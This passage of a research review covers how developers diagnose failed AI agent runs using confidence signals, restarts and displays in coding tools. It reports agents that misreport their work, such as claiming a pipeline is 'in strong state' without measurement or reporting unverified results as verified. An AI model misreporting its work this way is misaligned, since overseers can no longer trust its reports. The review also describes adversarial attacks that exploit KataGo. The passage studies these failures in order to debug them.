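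Human labels have similar problems. A software engineer labelled some of the same runs, but the success rate did not drop at five of the ten labels that Shen and colleagues could check. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 cases from a widely used set of human labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of those, the agent had tried several plans in one session, each with its own mistake.

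Mistakes are also too common for the earliest one to be a reliable guide. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381, an average of 7.6 per run. Apart from the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 62% of these errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 36.9% of successful runs.

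Anyone who labels a "first error" should therefore specify whether it means the earliest false statement, the most damaging step, or the last step from which the agent could still recover. The choice affects what a developer does next. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the larger agent where a fresh start was clearly better than continuing would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. This assumes that the measured signal never interrupts a successful run. They estimate that restarting at a judge's label would instead lower the success rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also interrupt runs that were going well. In a real trial, fresh starts on the failed runs succeeded 39% of the time, against 26% for continuing.

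### Testing a cause by changing the run

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", automates the last stage of the procedure for teams of language-model agents. It splits the log into trials, each running from one plan to the next. For every trial, a language model proposes which step was faulty and why, then edits the plan or instruction at that point. The system keeps everything before the edit and reruns the task from there three times.

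A hypothesis counts as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. On three sets of web-research tasks, with agents built on GPT-4o, Ma and colleagues found support for 15 to 35% of the hypotheses and refuted 14 to 24%. Another 29 to 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit. The rest led to partial progress.

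In one refuted case, the model attributed a browsing agent's failure to not finding a data file about train passengers. The agent followed the edit's instruction to open the file, but the runs still failed because it had already had the file open the first time.

In one inconclusive case, a browsing agent needed a link at the bottom of a long article, and the edit was an instruction to go straight there. The agent moved down one screen and stopped because it had no tool for jumping to the end of a page. Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three cases it could not solve before. A developer who blamed the failure on poor judgement might have retrained the agent without fixing the problem.

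The edits turned failure into success in 18 to 28% of the web-research trials and in 49% of trials on a set of mathematics problems. Asking the system to criticise and revise its final answer fixed none of 26 failed web-research cases. Success after an edit is still weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a restart sometimes succeeds without an edit. The developer should run the unedited version at least as many times as the edited one and compare their success rates.

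### Four patterns and what to check next

Comparing confidence with the outcome gives the developer a starting point for the hypothesis.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong | A gap in training, or missing information | Supply the information and restart |
| Sure and wrong | A bad value estimate, a wrong goal or an exploited weakness | Change one suspected feature of the situation and see whether confidence and behaviour change |
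| Unsure and right | Several good actions, or luck | Repeat the step and run each alternative to the end |
| Confidence falls only after the error | The agent got the evidence late, or ignored it earlier | Restart from steps before the fall, working backwards |

An agent might be 30% sure of how to call an unfamiliar date library and get the call wrong. The developer can then add the library's manual to the agent's context and restart the agent. If it now succeeds, it lacked information, and a tool for looking up manuals may be enough. If it still fails, and also fails at similar tasks, it probably needs more training.

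The log of a failed run may already contain evidence of the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action had appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, such as by writing "please verify", but nobody followed it up. More information would not have helped in such cases unless someone also changed how the system responds to doubt.

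### Sure and wrong

When an agent expresses high confidence before a failure, the developer should check what that confidence was based on. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a training method for other agents. It wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Each of its optimistic statements followed a code change or a job launch, not a measurement.

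KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, is a clearer case because its developers publish everything needed to replay its losses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. It loses to human amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

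For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99%. The figure then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after it had irreversibly lost. In some games the figure swung wildly before it settled. As with AlphaGo, a developer who began looking for the cause at the move where the figure fell would have started too late in the game. The attacker's own value network, which had trained on such games, gave less confident predictions that changed much more slowly. A wide gap between the predictions of two such networks might have provided a warning that KataGo's figure alone did not.

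Wang and colleagues tested possible causes directly. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, so too little search alone does not explain the losses. They also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer and then diverged strongly in a few places in the 26th. This suggests a bad value estimate for ring-shaped groups. A wrong goal is less likely, because KataGo was searching for winning moves but its forecast of winning was wrong. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had learned the wrong goal, which became clear only when researchers moved the coin.

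KataGo's developer suggested a deeper cause. The program used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a strong Go program that used a vision transformer, which lacks that built-in preference for neighbourhoods. This program had the same weakness. The researchers now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

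They also tested whether defences that stop a known attack can stop a new one. The table gives the attacker's win rate and, where it matters, the number of positions the defending program examined per move (in brackets).

| Defence | Known attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's practice games (December 2023 version) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% (65,536) |
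| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

KataGo's developer added more examples in early 2024, and another new attack beat the resulting version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers lowered the attack's average success from 70%, though Tseng and colleagues describe the network as still vulnerable. The defences made new attacks harder to produce, but most of those that worked again used rings, in shapes that a human player would handle easily. After a repair of this kind, a developer should look for variants of the failure before trusting a display of 99% again.

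### Unsure and right

Low confidence during a successful run often means the agent had several reasonable options. *Last Step Matters* describes an agent that had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over its first four searches, its confidence fell from 70% to 55%, but these low figures applied to lines of search it was about to abandon. On the fourth search it combined the clues, found Francis L. Bartels, and ended at 95% confidence.

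Changes of direction like this occurred in 87% of runs on one set of web-research questions, on average 8.5 times per run. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. A developer reading such a log should give more weight to the confidence after the last change of direction.

To rule out luck, the developer can restart the agent from the uncertain step. If 18 of 20 restarts succeed by different routes, the agent had several good options. If only four do, the original success was luck, and the underlying problem will recur.

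Treating an agent's doubt as an error can do harm. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) inserted corrections into 1,864 recorded runs, at every step except the last, and let the agents continue. On tasks that involve writing code to operate simulated apps, all four kinds of correction lowered the average score when inserted at a random step of a successful run. The largest average loss was 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

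### Confidence that falls after the error

An agent's mistake tends to cause later problems that are more visible than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one of its examples, a browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately may identify one of those attempts as the mistake instead of the click.

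Explicit error messages contribute to the delay. In the household simulations, all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested generally lowered their confidence after an error message, such as a report that the robot could not reach its destination. A fall may therefore show only when the model received the message. It may also mean nothing in particular. In the coding runs of Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell about as much in the successes as in the failures.

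Studies of token entropy give conflicting results. *ACPO* (2026) compared right and wrong solutions to the same mathematics problems and found that entropy was similar before the first mistake and higher in the wrong solutions only afterwards. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports sharp spikes in entropy where the faulty reasoning begins. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the relationship between entropy and errors depended on the software that ran the agent. Wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones with one program, but long wrong runs had low entropy with another. A developer would need to test how entropy behaves in their own system before using it to find where a mistake began.

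Li and colleagues' restarts provide the most direct test of whether uncertainty can locate the right step to correct. A combination of 14 uncertainty signals, all based on token probabilities, identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failed run, the signals' ranking of the steps was almost unrelated to how much correcting each step helped. The best signal for this, P(True), had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of one common kind of correction, and it was among the weakest at detecting failure in one of the two agents. The step where a correction helps most may not be the step where the mistake occurred, but these results are a reason not to simply go to the least confident step.

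Using information from later steps can improve the guess. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a language model's attention, which measures how strongly the model uses each part of the text, to estimate how much each step relies on earlier ones. They then pass signs of trouble in a step back to the earlier steps it relied on. With Qwen3.5-9B, this found the labelled step in 23 to 62% of failed runs, depending on the data set. Some of the data sets rely on human labels of the first error and so have the weaknesses of such labels.

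The developer can find the cause with fewer runs by halving the range of steps to search each time. If confidence fell at step 40, the developer restarts from step 20. If most of those runs succeed, the cause came later, and the next restarts begin at step 30. If most fail, they begin at step 10. This works well when one step caused most of the drop in the agent's chance of success. When the drop was gradual, the search narrows the cause to a stretch of the run rather than a single step.

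### Diagnosis and repair by users

People without training in machine learning can do much of this procedure if the tools are simple enough. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, built a system for repairing a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. A user pauses the game, goes back to the frame where the problem started, and asks why the bot chose an action or why it didn't choose another. The answer lists the most important features of the scene, the bot's next goal, and how sure it is that the action is safe or dangerous. The wording is based on the bot's learned estimate of what will happen next, and "certain", for example, means a probability above 90%.

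The user can then edit the explanation by choosing a better action, a different goal, or other features of the scene. The system builds a small practice level that matches the edit and rewards the bot only for the chosen goal. It applies what the bot learns to every similar situation in the game. Computing a repair takes 5 to 30 seconds.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi gave 13 people a bot with three faults that stopped it from finishing a level. Twelve repaired the bot well enough for it to finish the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Most users said it was very important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began.

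The uncertainty wording could mislead users. One fault made Mario run into enemies when coins were above him, yet the bot's explanation described running right as certain to be safe. A user who trusted this would have looked elsewhere for the cause. The fix was to tell the bot to jump and to aim at killing the enemy.

To find the causes of the faults, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new bots with altered rewards. Two still had all three faults. The other six had only the fault with the coins, which suggests that a wrong estimate of what would happen caused that fault and badly chosen rewards caused the other two. Each bot took hours to train, but the test distinguished a bad estimate from a wrong goal, which one could not do from the word "certain".

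The study had no group that worked without the uncertainty information, so its results can't show how much that information helped. Users' own accounts suggest that it was not what helped them most. When asked which part of the comparison between actions was most useful, users named the change in the scene that would have made the bot act differently in 39% of answers, and the information about danger in 17%.

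Language models can now both diagnose and repair an agent's failures. Qi and colleagues' system searches the log for statements that contradict the instructions or earlier results, checks whether the agent fixed each error, and turns the unfixed one into advice for another attempt. This advice raised success on the same tasks by 10.8% on average. Advice drawn from a small set of past failures raised success on new tasks by 5.7%.

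## How developers and users read confidence displays

A confidence signal can pass every test and still mislead readers who misunderstand what it refers to. Programmers have tried several displays in experiments, and the most helpful ones also pointed them to something they could check or change.

### A dashboard for conflicting goals

XRL-DINE is a dashboard for developers whose reinforcement learning agents manage running software. In its user studies, the agent manages a simulated website and can add or remove servers or change how often pages include optional content such as recommendations. Three sub-agents estimate the value of each action for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest total.

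The dashboard's "Uncertain Action" panel adapts one of Sequeira and Gervasio's interestingness elements. It flags a step when at least one sub-agent strongly prefers an action that the agent did not take. Suppose keeping the current servers is worth 6 for satisfaction, 1 for revenue and 3 for costs, while adding a server is worth 5, 3 and 1. The totals are 10 and 9, so the agent keeps the current servers, but the panel can flag the step because the revenue sub-agent prefers adding one. If all three sub-agents slightly preferred keeping the current servers, the panel would not flag the step, even if the totals were just as close.

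The panel therefore shows a conflict between goals, and a developer who assumed that every flag marked a gap in training would misread it. The dashboard can also explain the choice by generating a sentence that names the goal the rejected action would have served and the goal that took priority.

*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of software engineers, 73 people in all, only one of which had the dashboard. The study recorded how well each group answered questions about the agent's decisions, how sure people were of their answers, and how the group with the dashboard used it.

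In an earlier round, Metzger and colleagues gave the dashboard to all 54 participants, most of them students or researchers. Each answered eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the agent's record. They got 76% right, compared with 21% expected from guessing, and took an average of 77 seconds per question. On the questions about why the agent had made a decision and how certain it had been, they got 72% right. Only 22 participants correctly answered all the questions that checked their understanding of the introduction, and those 22 got 82% of the main questions right.

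Metzger and colleagues did not include a group without the dashboard in the earlier round because they thought its members could only guess. But an engineer with an ordinary log might do better than chance. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a no-explanation condition in every study, partly to check whether people's answers are close to random. Even with such a group, the study could not establish whether the uncertainty panel helped, because any difference would reflect the whole dashboard, including its charts of rewards and actions.

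The panel also depends on a threshold for how strong a sub-agent's preference must be. Metzger and colleagues could make the same record contain almost no flags or a flag at every step by changing this threshold. A developer who compares two agents by counting flags has to check that the threshold was the same for both.

### Highlighting uncertain code

Coding tools can highlight doubtful parts of the code itself. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution by Codex, an OpenAI model from that period. The programmers did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.7, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had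 asked six other programmers to repair each solution and marked every token that at least four of them changed.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

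The low-probability highlights had no measurable benefit. Programmers worked significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones, but only marginally faster than with none. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes the averages harder to interpret, since 70% of programmers reached it when they had no highlights or low-probability ones, compared with 44% when they had likely-edit ones.

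One task was to write a number in base 7, and the only error the tests detected was an extra 0 in every answer. The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return", while the likely-edit highlight marked only the 0. As in "Two phrasings", a token can have a low probability simply because the model had several acceptable ways to continue.

Highlighting a token made programmers much more likely to edit it only if a change there seemed plausible. They edited 65% of the likely-edit tokens with highlights and 47% without them. For low-probability tokens, they edited 26% with highlights and 23% without.

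Deleting the 0 was enough to pass the tests, but the code still didn't handle one special case. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this incomplete repair, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Highlights can mark only existing code, so they can't mark a missing line. Several programmers also told the researchers that they assumed unmarked code was correct, so highlighting doubtful code can discourage people from checking the rest.

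The likely-edit highlights were a best case because they came from repairs to the same code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) works towards something similar for new code by estimating how likely each line and token is to be correct. Token probabilities alone are a poor basis for these estimates. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that the probabilities of the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program did not reliably separate right programs from wrong ones. On one benchmark, two models were more confident in these tokens when the program was wrong.

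### Adding alternatives and reasons

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding assistant that combines the model's uncertainty with a second model's judgement of how much the alternatives would change the program, and highlights only a handful of decisions. For each one, the user can open a list of alternatives with a short explanation of how they differ. If the assistant stores passwords with a fast scrambling function, for example, the list may include a slower one that makes stolen passwords harder to recover.

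Eighteen programmers, mostly students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that offered up to five complete versions of the code. With HiLDe, they left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.9. They also spent longer on each suggestion before accepting it, 76 seconds compared with 36.

The programmers were about equally confident in their solutions with either assistant, at 4.4 out of 5 with HiLDe and 4.5 with the ordinary one. Yet every solution they wrote for the password task with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. They had little training in security, and nothing in the finished code alerted them to the problem.

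HiLDe didn't help with every flaw. In a task about restricting access to one folder, many programmers picked an alternative that blocked one route out of the folder, but none picked the function that would also have blocked shortcuts to files elsewhere.

The experiment tested highlights, alternatives and explanations together. Since low-probability highlights alone had not helped in the earlier study, the explained alternatives were probably important. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants saw little use for a mock-up that showed alternative tokens, because they could retype a token faster. But they were mostly fixing small slips, whereas HiLDe's users often had to choose between functions they hadn't known about.

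### Confidence ratings in coding products

Cognition added coloured confidence ratings to its coding agent, Devin, in May 2025. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), Devin gives a green, yellow or red rating at the start of a session, after it makes a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and the answers can raise the rating. Devin waits for the user's approval when it is unsure about its plan and otherwise proceeds.

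A low rating can therefore help explain why Devin paused, just as an error threshold explains why an agent hands a task to a person. The questions are more informative than the colour because they can show what Devin was missing.

Cognition reports that tasks rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end in merged code, meaning code that a team accepted into its project. A developer can't tell from this ratio how far to trust green. Suppose there were equal numbers of green and red tasks and no yellow ones. If 80% of the green tasks and 40% of the red ones ended in a merge, the AUROC of the colours would be 0.71. If the rates were 20% and 10%, it would be 0.60, and four in five green tasks would end without merged code. Both cases fit the reported ratio, and Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents are often overconfident.

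Cognition doesn't report the number of sessions, the result for yellow ratings, or which of a session's ratings it counted. A rating from the start of a session is a forecast based on the user's original request, while a later one may reflect answers the user has since given. The colours might also only separate easy tasks from hard ones.

Merging is also an imperfect measure of success. Users see the colours, so they may abandon red tasks early or put more work into green ones, which would widen the gap even if the ratings were poor. *Waypoint* (2026) cites evidence that people who repeatedly review changes written by agents come to approve more of them and leave fewer comments on the code.

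Coding products now attach scores and colours to several different things:

- Devin can rate tickets, the entries in a team's list of work. In Cognition's *Bulk plan backlog*, green means that Devin can handle the ticket alone, yellow that it has questions, and red that a human engineer should probably take it.
- Devin Review, which Cognition uses to check proposed changes, labels possible bugs by confidence level. High confidence in a bug is bad news about the code, whereas high confidence in a ticket is good news.
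- The review tool Greptile gives each proposed change a score from 0 to 5. Greptile's *The code reviewer that catches real bugs* calls this a confidence score and presents it as a guide to how safe the change is to merge. Greptile's *First PR review* adds that 3 out of 5 is more serious for a payments feature than for an internal script, so the reader has to take the cost of failure into account.
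- The timeline in Cognition's *Session Insights*, which a user can generate after a Devin session, marks serious problems in red, medium ones in yellow and useful results in green. These colours describe what happened, not how confident Devin was at the time.

A user who moves between Devin's displays could easily mistake a green mark in the timeline for a sign that Devin had been confident. A written label such as "useful result" would prevent this.

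GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring* (2026) describes a planned score that people would see before handing a plan to a coding agent. As of April 2026, GitLab had not decided how to compute or display it. It was considering signals such as whether the plan filled in every section of a template and stated how to judge the result. A score based on these signals would measure how complete the plan was, not the agent's chance of carrying it out successfully.

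Developers can also collect data to check their own product's confidence labels. According to Cognition's 2026 release notes, an analytics page has shown since November whether people fixed, rejected or ignored the problems that Devin Review found. If a team also recorded each problem's confidence label, it could check whether people fix high-confidence problems more often. This would still be a rough check, because the label itself may make people more likely to act.

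### Understanding an agent's behaviour

Confidence can also help select which moments people see, without being displayed itself. Sequeira and Gervasio tested their interestingness elements in an online survey about the Frogger agents. Participants watched short videos of an agent, assembled using different combinations of the elements, and judged how capable it was. Videos that showed a variety of important moments helped people judge this correctly. A video made only from moments when the agent was uncertain might give a poor impression of an agent that usually does well.

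Other experiments use explanations closer to reasons. In one, 124 non-experts tried to understand an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of what the agent was paying attention to, some saw bars with its predictions of each type of future reward, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than a control group. The bars are value estimates divided by source, so this result suggests that even a detailed forecast may need to come with information about what in the scene the agent was using.

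| Display | What people saw | Did it show confidence? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRL-DINE | Conflicts between goals, with charts of states, rewards and actions | Only in the loose sense of "Uncertain Action" | 76% of answers right in the first round |
| Low-probability highlights | Tokens to which the model gave a low probability | Yes | No measurable benefit |
| Likely-edit highlights | Tokens that other programmers had changed | No, a forecast of edits | Faster work than with low-probability highlights |
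| HiLDe | Important uncertain choices, with explained alternatives | Yes, along with reasons | 31% fewer vulnerabilities |
| Frogger videos | Clips of varied important moments | No | Better judgements of the agent's ability |
| Strategy game | Attention maps and predicted rewards | Predicted rewards only | Better understanding with both together |

People's confidence can be a poor guide to whether a display has worked. Programmers who tried HiLDe were about equally confident in their code with both assistants, although the code they wrote with HiLDe was safer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests measuring whether people's accuracy at debugging an agent rises with their confidence.

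*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) similarly found that researchers' confidence in evaluating AI-written code was unrelated to how many ways of checking it they reported (correlation 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence that the tool could do the task (0.33). This doesn't show that the confident researchers were wrong, since one thorough check can be worth more than several quick ones. But a team can't assume that a colleague who feels able to judge an agent's code has checked it carefully.

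### From lay users to developers

A developer who sees an unexpected confidence of 85% can read the log, run the tests or restart the agent, while a member of the public may only be able to accept or refuse its help. Experiments on whether lay users rely on an agent are therefore weak evidence of whether developers can diagnose its faults.

Misreadings of a display probably carry over better, since the people who assumed unmarked code was correct were professional programmers. Some of them also equated uncertainty with error and found it odd that a tool would highlight its own mistakes instead of fixing them.

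Experience still affects what people can do with a display. In the highlighting study, programmers with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. Less experienced programmers also had more trouble deciding how to respond to a highlight. The least experienced group had only four people, and the gap partly reflects general programming skill.

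The XRL-DINE participants also had to know only about software engineering, not about how an agent learns. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) comes closer to a developer's work, since it tested whether explanations help developers spot an agent's abnormal behaviour and find its limitations. None of these experiments tested whether a record of an agent's changing chance of success helps developers find the cause of a failure.

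### Choosing a display

Most participants in the highlighting study disliked exact percentages on tokens, and many preferred darker or lighter shading. One said the difference between 80% and 90% mattered little to them. Participants were reacting to mock-ups, so the study doesn't show that people work better with shading, but their reactions are a reason not to put percentages throughout code.

Categories make most sense when each one calls for a different action, as with Devin's ticket ratings. But they also hide differences. If green starts at 70%, a score of 71% looks the same as 99% but different from 69%. A developer investigating a failure needs to see the figure behind the colour and a record of past results. A label such as "Green: 64 of the last 80 tasks merged" would give the rate that Cognition's ratio leaves out.

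A single score for a whole solution did not show programmers where to look. One said a low score would probably make them throw away the code and start again. Too much detail was also unhelpful. Another participant found so many low-probability highlights that they ignored all of them. Several suggested one mark for each line or for each block of code that does a particular job.

Participants also wanted to know why the model was uncertain. These experiments didn't test whether separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would help, and the two are hard to separate reliably. Users can more easily act on a sentence about the missing information, such as "I don't know which dates you mean". The display can show one figure first and explain why the model is uncertain when the user asks.

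Whether to show a final score or a timeline depends on what the reader needs to do. In the invented run where the agent edited the wrong file, its final confidence of 30% would be enough to make a reviewer check the repair. Only a timeline would show that its confidence had been 85% during the wrong edit. The timeline should include the agent's observations and actions, so the developer can see what it had just read or done when its confidence changed.

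The display should also keep old ratings. If a yellow rating turns green after the user answers a question, the latest colour alone doesn't show that the agent needed help. This matters when a later run fails on a similar request and nobody is there to answer the agent's question.

Frequent updates can distract people while they work. Participants in the highlighting study generally disliked the idea of highlights that changed as they edited, and some preferred a button to refresh them. A tool can record every change in confidence for later analysis and interrupt users only when they have a decision to make.

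A team can test its confidence display on recorded failures whose causes it has already confirmed by restarting the agent. Half of the developers get the log with the display, and the other half get only the log. The team then compares how often each group finds the cause, how long it takes, and how sure the developers are of their answers. If the display makes developers surer but no more accurate, the team should change or remove it.
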